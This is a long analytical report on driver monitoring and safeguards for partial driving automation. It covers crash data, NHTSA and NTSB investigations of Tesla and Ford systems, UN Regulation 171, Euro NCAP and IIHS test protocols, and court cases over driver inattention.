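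A more serious objection is that annoyed drivers may stop using the feature. FIA Region I (2026), the European branch of the international motoring federation, found that trust in lane-keeping assistance and use of it were too low to realise its safety potential. In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), Jessica Cicchino, senior vice president for research at IIHS, cites research in which only about half of drivers kept lane departure prevention turned on, even in cars that remembered the setting. She also cites a study of General Motors cars in which 28% of those with Super Cruise never used it. None of this evidence shows that strict monitoring drove people away, because drivers may have found the features clumsy, unnecessary or hard to switch on.

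People who stop using partial automation keep their automatic emergency braking, a separate feature that works whether or not the car is steering itself. Cars with this feature have up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes, according to an analysis published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. So giving up partial automation makes the roads more dangerous only if it adds protection beyond what emergency braking provides.

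The expected-harm rule seems the best basis for a design because it can account for abandonment and false alerts as well as crashes. The worst-case rule is a useful check when estimates of harm are poor. Bystanders may die if a maker underestimates the danger of long lapses, whereas overestimating it gives careful drivers more reminders than they need. That difference justifies a safeguard floor, a minimum strictness that applies to every driver, set with the least vigilant foreseeable driver in mind.

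### Whether partial automation makes driving safer

The strength of the abandonment objection depends on whether partial automation prevents crashes, which is disputed. *IIHS-HLDI research finds little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes* (IIHS, 2024) quotes Harkey comparing partial automation to "power windows or heated seats". But Tesla's executives have said their system is up to ten times safer than a human driver.

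IIHS's best evidence is Cicchino's study of police-reported crashes in 17 American states between 2013 and 2022. She compared cars with partial automation to cars of the same make that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. On motorway-type roads, Nissan Rogues with partial automation (ProPILOT Assist) had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with emergency braking alone, though the result was borderline statistically significant.

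Cicchino also found a larger difference, 43%, on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where few people would have had ProPILOT Assist on. The system can't prevent crashes when it is off, so something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Headlights are one possible explanation, because the difference in crashes where a car left its lane was greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist more often had the better headlights.

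For BMWs, Cicchino found 11% fewer lane-departure crashes with partial automation than with lane departure prevention alone. The confidence interval runs from 32% fewer to 17% more, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit or a modest harm. The cars were early designs, and Cicchino didn't know how often drivers used the systems. The Highway Loss Data Institute, the insurance research body affiliated with IIHS, had reported "early evidence" in a bulletin that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but added that more research was necessary. Later work did not confirm this early finding.

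Cicchino's estimate of the possible benefit is perhaps more informative than her crash rates. In 2021, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end or unintended lane-departure crashes on interstate highways, the kind these systems might prevent. If drivers used the feature for half of their interstate miles, a perfect system could prevent about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those. The possible benefit is larger for systems that also work on city streets, as Tesla's does.

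Tesla has data from far more miles. It recorded 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged in Canada and the United States, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Electrek reports that Tesla compares this with one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which makes its own cars look eight times safer. Chance can move a rate based on 830 collisions by only a few per cent, so any serious error must come from Tesla's choice of what to compare.

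The Reuters investigation found several such errors. Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag or similar device deployed, but it compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are milder. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former federal statistician, redid the ten-times comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides and got a ratio of about three. He did not conclude that the system is three times safer, because other flaws remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of newer cars. Tesla also leaves out crashes that happen more than five seconds after the system switches off, although federal rules require makers to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after. Carrier Management reports that ten of the 11 traffic-safety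 researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called the result misleading marketing.

A fairer test compares Teslas with the system on to Teslas with it off. Koopman did this with the figures Tesla published in November 2025 and got an advantage of 1.8 times, before correcting for anything else. The dossier for European regulators makes a similar comparison in more detail. On non-highway roads, cars using the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

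These numbers deserve more attention than the headline claims, but they still don't isolate the effect of the system, because drivers choose when to switch it on and may prefer clear weather and light traffic. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for congestion, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that readers should not treat the results as causal estimates. These factors may matter a lot. During highway lane changes, for example, minor collisions were 99% less frequent with the system on, which is hard to attribute to better steering alone. People driving manually sometimes change lanes to escape an emergency, and any collisions that result would count against manual driving.

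Outsiders can't settle the matter with public data. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports but does not require makers to submit the miles their cars have driven, as two senators complained in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). The agency said it was reviewing the letter (Kirkham, 2026, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data*). In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal records that Tesla had partly redacted (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Without mileage, no one can tell from a count of deaths whether the rate is high or low.

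Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That result doesn't show how safe supervised systems are either, because Waymo's cars don't depend on a supervisor whose attention may fade. The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review of 59 studies, found that drivers paid less attention with partial automation than in manual driving. A supervised system has to prevent enough crashes to make up for that lower attention.

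Driver assistance may therefore have a real benefit, especially in newer systems, but the evidence does not support much confidence in its size. Koopman thinks a proper comparison might or might not show that Tesla's system makes driving more dangerous. Even a real benefit would not by itself justify weak safeguards. Tesla attributes its low collision rates partly to driver monitoring, so its figures reflect the combined effect of the system and its safeguards. Deciding how strict the safeguards should be requires comparing the same system with stricter and looser ones.

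The invented fleet shows how large the safety benefit of partial automation would have to be for abandonment to matter. If every lapse again counts equally and stricter safeguards halve the lapses of the ten least vigilant drivers, they remove 100 units of harm. If partial automation has no safety benefit, careful drivers who give it up lose only convenience. If Koopman's figure of 1.8 is right, each careful driver who returns to manual driving adds 0.8 units, so all ninety together would add only 72. On Tesla's most favourable figure, a 69% reduction, manual driving is about 3.2 times as harmful and each departure adds 2.2 units. The stricter safeguards would then do more harm than good if they led more than 45 of the ninety careful drivers to give up the feature.

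## What regulators and courts expect makers to foresee

Regulators and courts expect carmakers to guard against misuse they could reasonably foresee. When a carmaker fails to do so, a regulator can press for a recall or refuse to approve the car, and a jury can award damages.

Under a standard of reasonably foreseeable misuse, a carmaker must account for the people who will actually drive the car, including some who will text, drink or fall asleep. If the law considered only drivers who follow the instructions, almost any partial automation would pass, because those drivers watch the road and take over in time. The maker doesn't have to prevent every abuse. The word "reasonably" excludes freak cases, and makers are usually expected to take sensible precautions rather than perfect ones.

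Neither the American findings on Autopilot nor the United Nations rules that apply in Europe specify how common a misuse must be before a maker has to plan for it. Rarity is a weak excuse when fleets are large. Tesla's 2023 recall of Autopilot covered 2,031,220 cars, so a habit shared by one owner in a thousand would involve about 2,000 of them. The excuse also weakens with time. The first driver to hang a weight on the steering wheel may have surprised carmakers, but the trick has since appeared in videos. Even the owner's manual can count against a maker, because forbidding a practice there shows that the company had thought of it.

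### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA, the federal agency that handles safety defects in American cars, applied this standard to Autopilot in investigation EA22002, which ran from June 2022 to April 2024. It grew out of an earlier inquiry into Teslas that had crashed at emergency scenes. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to the closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), they excluded 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the largest group, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of those crashes killed a total of 14 people.

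For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports a time of five seconds or more in 59 cases, including at least ten seconds in 19, and less than two seconds in only eight. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 155 metres in five seconds. A driver who reacts in a second and a half and brakes hard on a dry road can stop in about 120 metres.

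In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable records, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. The figure for steering was 78%. One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA's investigators inspected the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

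These percentages don't show how often people stop watching the road with Autopilot on. Drivers who look up in time don't crash, so in any set of collisions with visible obstacles, most drivers will have reacted late, whatever they were driving. NHTSA published no comparable figures for manual driving.

The more damaging finding for Tesla is that the drivers had met its monitoring criteria at the time. NHTSA says this of the drivers as a group and does not count individual cases, but it means Tesla could not blame the crashes simply on people who had ignored its safeguards. If a maker's criteria assume that a driver holding the wheel is also watching the road, its system will miss drivers who hold the wheel while looking at something else.

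The other two groups of crashes involved different kinds of misuse, though drivers in either group might have been trying to use the car properly. In 111 crashes, the driver seems to have turned the wheel enough to switch off Autosteer without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. Investigators studied 55 of these closely and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver's input. The other 145 crashes happened on wet or otherwise slippery roads, where Tesla advised against using Autopilot but did not stop drivers from switching it on.

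NHTSA objected mainly that Autopilot had weak checks on the driver, even though it did a great deal of the driving and was easy to switch on. Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to steer along with it, and switched Autosteer off if they persisted. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed on their own. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors preferred words such as "assist" and "team".

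If NHTSA is right, whether driver monitoring is adequate depends on how often the system needs the driver's help. A weak check might be enough for a system that often needs help, because the driver has to stay involved, but it could be dangerous on a system that goes for an hour without a mistake. A maker that improves its steering software therefore has to reassess its safeguards, even if its drivers have not changed.

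### What the crash counts leave out

NHTSA acknowledged that it knew little about the crash rate. Tesla learns of most crashes from data that the car transmits, which requires a mobile signal and an antenna that survives the impact. It largely receives such data only when an airbag or similar device has fired, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. Most of the other makers that NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to report crashes. The agency therefore gave weight to the circumstances of each crash, such as how long the hazard had been visible, instead of ranking makers by the number of crashes they had reported.

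Later figures show how misleading a ranking would have been. Tesla may well have more crashes than other makers, but it also hears about far more of them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules, reviewed the reports that makers filed under a federal order between July 2021 and December 2025. Tesla had filed 2,439, about 85% of the total, while nine other makers had filed fewer than ten each. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Tesla's cars had automatically alerted the company to 83% of its incidents. Ford learned of one fatal crash from a message board post and of another when the NTSB contacted it.

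A standard based on what makers can foresee works best alongside a duty to find out how people use the cars, because a company that collects little data can more easily say that it did not know. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to record whether the system was on and what alerts it gave, and to notify the maker after a serious crash. NHTSA had planned to consider wider recording requirements but dropped the plan in 2025.

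### A recall that drivers could partly undo

In December 2023, after several meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every model it had built with Autopilot. In its recall filing (23V-838), Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five parts of the remedy. Tesla made the attention warnings larger and moved them higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y. It tightened monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on and when the car approaches traffic lights and similar controls away from motorways. It also introduced the week-long suspension for repeated lockouts.

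The fifth part dealt with drivers who switch off the automatic steering by accident. Tesla added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. With this option on, an accidental override also switches off the cruise control, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice. But on cars already on the road, the option was off until the owner turned it on in a menu, and the owner could turn it off again, even while driving.

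Drivers who don't realise that the steering assistance has switched off are unlikely to search the menus for an optional safeguard. Those who find it are probably the ones who read the release notes, and they may have been at little risk to begin with. The option can help people who choose it, but it is a poor response to a finding about drivers who don't know they have a problem.

NHTSA closed EA22002 on 25 April 2024 because of the recall, and on the same day opened a new investigation, RQ24009, into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites the optional part of the remedy, the agency's own early tests, and crashes in cars that already had the update. It lists 20 such crashes, nine of them frontal, and no injuries. Without a mileage figure, that count can't show that the remedy failed, since nobody expected it to prevent every crash. The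 tests are harder to dismiss because, with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that followed activation, which made the agency question how permanent the remedy was.

The agency asked Tesla how many cars had the single-pull option switched on each week, which would show whether many owners had chosen it. It also asked for the number and dates of every car's "strikes" for inattention. If Tesla supplied these records, they could help show whether the least vigilant drivers are the same people from one month to the next, which the month-long study of 14 drivers left open. Family members may share a car, which would make the records less precise, but data from two million cars would offset much of that noise.

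NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion to RQ24009. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi raised the issue with the agency again in a September 2026 letter about drivers filmed asleep. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's cabin camera on drivers who wear sunglasses or hats or who block the lens, and what it had learned from Tesla about how often drivers sleep. According to his office, he also asked what findings would lead NHTSA to treat the monitoring as a safety defect. This is perhaps the letter's most useful question, because every maker could learn from a published answer what NHTSA considers a defect. He asked for a written reply by 30 September.

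NHTSA is investigating whether Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in 3.2 million Teslas, recognises when conditions such as fog have degraded its view of the road and warns the driver early enough. The investigation will not settle what makers are expected to foresee about inattentive drivers. A sleeping driver would benefit little from an early warning, and whether the car notices that the driver is asleep is a separate problem.

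### Approval before sale

NHTSA generally acts on a system after it has reached the public. In Europe, a maker needs approval first, and for newer partial automation the relevant rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. They came into force in September 2024. The regulation puts three general duties on the maker:

- Paragraph 5.1.1 requires a design that keeps the driver engaged with the driving task.
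- Paragraph 5.1.2 requires strategies to make sure the driver knows which mode the car is in and does not rely on the system too much.
- Paragraph 5.1.3 requires "effective measures to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver", and against tampering with the system's hardware or software.

The first two paragraphs refer to detailed requirements later in the text, such as monitoring both hands and gaze. The paragraph on misuse does not, so the approval authority has to decide what counts as effective. The authority can therefore respond to tricks nobody had thought of in 2024, but two authorities could reasonably reach different answers.

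The regulation leaves the driver responsible for driving at all times. But it also states that a good system can be expected to make people less careful, because they come to trust it and supervise it less, and that no rule can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the material they receive. NHTSA reasoned similarly about Autopilot, but the regulation requires the maker to deal with the problem before selling the car.

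UNECE defines "driver disengagement" as the *system's determination* that the driver can't currently supervise or intervene safely, so a driver whose lapse the sensors miss is not disengaged under the rules. For example, the car must not start a manoeuvre such as a lane change when it detects disengagement, but this protects nobody if the detection fails. Tesla was seeking relief from this kind of restriction when it asked, in its dossier, for permission to start manoeuvres whatever the monitor had detected.

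The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, thought the draft a clear improvement but too lenient. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, Mütze (2024) welcomed the addition of gaze monitoring to rules that had required a check only on the driver's hands. He also noted that the drafters had accepted the council's proposal not to count the dashboard as part of the road scene. His main objection was that, at higher speeds, drivers may look away for longer before the first warning than the European Union allows in its rules on distraction warnings for cars in general. Mütze argued that because assistance itself encourages distraction, a long delay undoes part of the benefit of monitoring, and the extra time does seem hard to justify.

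Regulators have since moved to allow these systems to do more. In January 2026 a UN working party adopted draft amendments, the "02 series", and sent them for a vote in June. They would let a car start manoeuvres by itself away from motorways and, for some periods, stop asking for hands on the wheel. They would also strengthen driver monitoring. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each stage added new uses and was not meant to correct safety failings. This didn't answer the request for evidence. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The drafting group later agreed to pause before starting the next phase, according to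 minutes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was the first big test of the regulation. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 after 18 months of work involving more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Popa reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. Owners must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can use the system.

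A distance of 1.6 million kilometres, or about a million miles, is too short to reveal much about crashes. Tesla's own American figures show one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system on. At that rate, the expected number of collisions over a million miles is about 0.2. A system five times worse would be expected to have one, and could easily have none. RDW must therefore have based its approval mainly on its assessment of the design, which Popa says has been confidential since Tesla asked for that in 2024. RDW may have done careful work, and five other countries have accepted its judgement, but the public can't see which kinds of misuse it thought foreseeable or why it found Tesla's measures effective.

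### Two Fords with cameras

Measuring torque at the steering wheel was a weak way to check attention, and two crashes in early 2024 show that using a camera does not solve the problem either. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while a camera follows their gaze and head position.

In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mach-E travelling at about 75 miles an hour at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. NTSB investigators recovered data on where the Ford driver looked in the last five seconds before the crash. He looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the road was too short for him to recognise a stationary car, but long enough to reset the timer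 for the next warning. In the 30 seconds before the crash, he had received two warnings and spent 14 to 20 seconds looking away from the road.

The second crash happened a week later in Philadelphia. The driver, who was impaired by alcohol, was doing about 72 mph in a 45-mph work zone when her car hit two stationary vehicles and killed both of their drivers. The camera system had recorded her as looking at the windscreen. Investigators suspected that she was looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When they put another person in the same position in a similar car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

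Both drivers counted as attentive by the car's criteria when they crashed, as did the drivers in the Autopilot crashes. Glancing up briefly from a screen and holding a phone in front of one's face are also among the most foreseeable kinds of misuse.

Ford designed BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 miles an hour, it does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars, and braking suddenly for a bridge is also dangerous. The compromise is defensible, but the owner's manual did not specifically mention it, and customers probably did not know about it. Drivers who don't know about this limit can hardly be extra watchful for stationary cars at 75 miles an hour.

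The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers set the speed assistance to as much as 20 miles an hour over the limit, and for allowing hands-free driving in work zones with reduced limits. UN Regulation 171 forbids a standing setting that exceeds the speed limit. But the board credited Ford for using a camera at all and for confining hands-free driving to mapped motorways.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. It also said that the limits of Ford's system contributed to the San Antonio crash and that poor integration of speed control contributed to the Philadelphia crash. It asked Ford to detect repeated short glances and phones in the driver's line of sight, and asked NHTSA to require every maker to do the same. The board had already asked NHTSA and SAE International in 2020 to develop monitoring standards that would "account for foreseeable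 misuse". SAE International never replied, and NHTSA is still doing research.

### "The driver was warned"

Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint. NHTSA's case against Autopilot didn't depend on a broken part either. Autopilot could work exactly as Tesla intended and still be defective, because its design did too little about how people would use it.

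Makers can argue more convincingly that drivers are responsible for their own conduct. Ford warns owners in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." Tesla gives much the same warning in its own manual. The driver in Philadelphia was drunk and speeding, which is illegal in any car. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still awaiting trial when Newsday carried the story. If makers had to pay for everything such drivers do, they might withdraw systems that other people use sensibly.

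Warnings are a sound defence when the driver's problem is ignorance, which it seldom was in these cases. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either Ford crash or in the partial-automation crashes it had investigated earlier. In one of those, a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, the driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. More instructions would probably not have changed that. The board concluded that designing systems to keep drivers involved works better than telling drivers to pay attention.

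A Florida jury held both the driver and the maker responsible for a crash involving driver assistance. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), which draws on Electrek's reporting.

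The jury did not accept that a driver's obvious fault clears the maker of liability. But the verdict is a poor guide for engineers because it doesn't establish which safeguard would have been enough, and another jury could divide the blame differently. Most of the award also has little to do with the 33% share of blame, since the punitive damages are nearly five times the compensation.

The verdict may be overturned or the award reduced on appeal. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million based on the $43 million figure. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court failed to apply a limit in Florida law. The court could reduce the award without ruling on whether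 Tesla should have foreseen a driver reaching for his phone.

Other cases have produced less guidance. Tesla settled another suit over a death involving Autopilot, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026), and a settlement leaves no ruling for other makers to follow. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has broken up a class action by consumers who say Tesla misled them about its cars' self-driving abilities, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. That case concerned Tesla's statements to buyers, not its safeguards for inattentive drivers.

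Legislators could also limit makers' liability in court. A Florida Senate bill would have done this for companies that make advanced driving systems, and would have allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. It stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it in the next session, according to 凤凰网. If such laws pass, regulators will bear more of the responsibility for making companies plan for careless drivers, and the US regulator still has no performance standard for driver monitoring.

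## Choosing sensors and testing them on difficult drivers

The United States has no official standard for driver monitoring, but carmakers can design their systems for the detailed tests published by IIHS and by Euro NCAP, the programme that awards safety stars to new cars in Europe. Euro NCAP's tests focus mostly on drivers whose faces are hard for a camera to read, and IIHS's on drivers who cover the camera or hang something on the wheel. A monitor has to cope with both kinds of driver, and whether it can depends first on what its sensors measure.

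### What the sensors detect and whom they miss

| Sensor | What it measures | Whom it misses | Whom it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | Drivers who nudge the wheel while looking elsewhere, or whose knee supplies the force | Drivers who hold the wheel lightly on a straight road |
| Capacitive touch | Skin on or near the rim | Drivers who hold the wheel while reading a phone | Drivers in gloves or with very dry hands |
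| Head tracking | The direction the face points | Drivers who look away by moving only their eyes | Drivers who turn their heads to check a mirror or a side road |
| Eye tracking | The direction of gaze and how far the eyelids are open | Drivers with a phone in line with the road, or with their minds elsewhere | Drivers whose eyelids open less than most people's |

Makers have relied on torque partly because power steering already needs a torque sensor. In the month-long Tesla study, drivers already had a hand on the wheel for about half of the alerts. Some of them may have needed a reminder because they were looking elsewhere, but a torque sensor can't detect that. According to IIHS, drivers could also pass the system's check by tapping the turn-signal stalk, which they can do without looking at the road. Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives no points for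 hands-on monitoring to a system that relies on torque alone.

A capacitive sensor detects the small electrical change that skin causes near the rim, so the driver only has to rest a hand on the wheel. It would probably have spared the Tesla drivers many of those alerts. But some hands are difficult for it to detect too. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) accepts a touch-sensitive substitute for a physical button only if it also responds to fingers that are cold, dry, calloused, scarred, oily or wet, and to gloves that don't conduct, conditions that also apply to hands on a steering wheel.

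Neither hand sensor detects where the driver is looking. A car needs a camera for that, and the simplest approach is to track the head. Euro NCAP calls a glance an "owl" movement if the head turns first and a "lizard" movement if the eyes move while the face stays forward. A head tracker detects only owl movements, so if two drivers read the same message on the same screen for the same time, only the one who turns her head gets a reminder. Eye tracking fixes this, but it needs a clear view of the pupils, which is much harder to get than a view of the head.

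Adding sensors doesn't automatically make a monitor more accurate. A car that sends a reminder whenever either of two sensors registers a problem catches more lapses but also gives the false alerts of both, while a car that waits until both agree misses every lapse that only one can detect. It makes more sense to have the sensors check different things. A camera can check whether the driver is looking at the road, and a touch sensor or a camera can check whether the hands are free to steer. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), the protocol behind its ratings, treats eyes and hands as separate requirements and allows hands to be off the wheel as long as they are ready to grab it.

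### How a good average can hide a failure

Euro NCAP asks carmakers for a dossier of test results before it awards points for monitoring. Its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests detection rates of 80% for most long glances away from the road, 60% for phone use, and 40% for both sleep and microsleeps (eye closures of one or two seconds). These rates are indicative, not pass marks, and carmakers average them across the people tested.

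The 40% detection rate could describe two very different monitors. If every driver has the same 40% chance of detection at each microsleep, someone who nods off five times has only an 8% chance of going undetected every time. But a monitor that detects every microsleep in four drivers out of ten and none in the other six has the same average, and those six would never get a warning, however often they nodded off.

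Small samples make such a failure easy to overlook. The suggested sample for distraction tests has about ten people, including two with very dark skin and one with eyelids that open only 6 to 8 mm. A monitor that worked perfectly on eight people and failed completely on the two with the darkest skin would score 80%. Results from two people are also weak evidence about a group. If the monitor failed for three-quarters of all drivers with very dark skin, it would still work for both of two randomly chosen drivers from that group about one time in 16.

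The maker also averages over the places where the test driver looks. The test has five locations for head-turning glances unrelated to driving, so a monitor that never detected a look into the passenger footwell, where dropped phones tend to land, could also average 80%. However, Euro NCAP requires makers to cover every location on its list, and its laboratories test at least half of the locations a maker claims to cover. These checks have a fair chance of revealing a location that the monitor always misses, but much less chance of revealing weak performance on one kind of face.

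False alerts can be just as uneven. The guidance suggests at most one false distraction alert in 20 hours of driving. If one driver in ten received all of them, that driver would get one every two hours. The guidance also defines a false alert by the maker's own definition of distraction, so a maker with a poor definition could frequently alert attentive drivers and still report few false alerts.

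A better report would give the detection rate and the false-alert rate for each test driver, and the manufacturer would set its target for the driver with the worst results. This requires more test drivers, particularly from the groups for whom the sensor performs poorly, but most of the extra cost is a one-time development cost.

### Whom the monitor has to work for

Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol partly addresses this by listing the ranges of drivers and conditions that a monitor must cover. A carmaker earns none of the 25 points for driver monitoring unless its system covers every range in full.

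The monitor must work for men and women aged 16 to 80, from small women (5th percentile) to tall men (95th percentile), in any seat position from which they can drive properly. It must also work for skin types 1 (very pale) to 6 (very dark) on the Fitzpatrick scale, and for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 mm.

The range of normal eyelid openings matters because many signs of drowsiness come from the lids. A drowsy driver whose eyes have drooped from 12 mm to 6 mm has the same opening as a fully alert driver at the bottom of the range. A monitor with one fixed threshold will either miss the drowsy driver or give the alert driver false warnings. To avoid both errors, the monitor must be calibrated to each driver's normal opening.

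The list also requires the monitor to work in light from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux by day, and when the driver has a short or long beard or wears clear glasses. It must also work with a face mask that covers the nose and mouth but not the eyes. It may stop working when the driver wears dark sunglasses, a hat or cap, or thick eyelash make-up, has a fringe over the eyes, or holds the top of the wheel with one hand. In those cases the car must inform the driver.

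Whether a driver camera can see through sunglasses depends on how much light the lenses pass at the wavelength the camera uses. Many driver cameras use infrared light, and two pairs that look equally dark to a person can pass very different amounts of it. The list requires the monitor to work through lenses that pass more than 70% of the light at the camera's wavelength and allows it to fail behind lenses that pass less than 15%. It sets no requirement for lenses in between.

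The list has other gaps. The 93-year-old woman in Tesla's video is over its upper age limit of 80. Makers must show that the monitor works while the driver is talking, but they need only describe any effect of eating, laughing, singing, smoking, sneezing or rubbing the eyes. The list also treats each difficulty separately, though real drivers can have several at once. An 80-year-old with narrow eyelids who wears a mask at night may be harder to monitor than any single entry would suggest.

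Euro NCAP checks the dossier with its own tests. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the test driver wears one randomly chosen accessory in each warning or intervention test: a baseball cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a mask. The driver acts out the lapses, normally simulating sleep by closing their eyes with their head held up. People who fall asleep often let their heads drop, so the test is a useful check on the eye tracker but only a rough imitation of falling asleep at the wheel. The laboratory also takes the car onto public roads, where the driver notes any warnings that come while they are alert and looking ahead. If these false warnings are a serious problem, Euro NCAP may withhold the points for that feature. Careful drivers benefit most from this check, because without it a monitor that flagged everyone would do very well in detection tests.

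### When the camera cannot see the driver

When something on Euro NCAP's second list stops the monitor from working, the car must show a message or sound an alert within ten seconds. It may sound the alert only once per journey, but it must keep the visual message on or repeat it every ten minutes or so. On cars with a camera in the instrument cluster, the tester checks this by gripping the top of the wheel so that a hand blocks the camera's view.

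As worded, Euro NCAP's rule requires the car to inform the driver only when monitoring is "non-functional", meaning that all of it is unavailable. If one part is unavailable, for instance because the eye tracker fails while the head tracker still works, the monitoring is "degraded" and no message is required. A driver in dark sunglasses may therefore get no message, although the car can no longer detect a glance that moves only the eyes. Carmakers could easily tell drivers about degraded monitoring too.

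Telling the driver that the monitor is blocked is reasonable in manual driving, where a person is steering anyway, but it isn't enough when assistance is on. A driver who covered the camera on purpose learns only that the monitor is blocked, as intended. To earn points for distraction monitoring in Euro NCAP's assisted-driving rating, a car must prevent the assistance from starting while the monitor is completely blocked. If the monitor fails during the drive, the assistance must end within ten seconds and stay off until the monitor is available again. Switching on the assistance must also switch the monitor back on if the driver had turned it off.

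IIHS tests the same situation more directly. Its engineers cover the camera with black foil, once before trying to switch on the assistance and once while it is running. They repeat both tests with the camera clear and the driver's face hidden by thin gauze draped over a cap, through which the driver can still see the road. The driver keeps both hands on the wheel and looks ahead throughout, so the car can only be responding to the blocked view, not to bad driving. To pass, the assistance must either not switch on or begin its alerts within seconds.

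These tests cover drivers who deprive the monitor of information, but drivers can also supply it with false information. IIHS tests for this by attaching a weight to the steering wheel while the driver holds a phone-sized block of foam in both hands. The car passes only if it still detects that the hands are off the wheel. A torque sensor alone is poorly suited to this, but a camera with a view of the hands can provide evidence that its reading is wrong. When two sensors give conflicting readings of whether the driver is ready, the car should act on the less favourable one. This will produce some false alerts, but a brief reminder is only a minor inconvenience to an honest driver.

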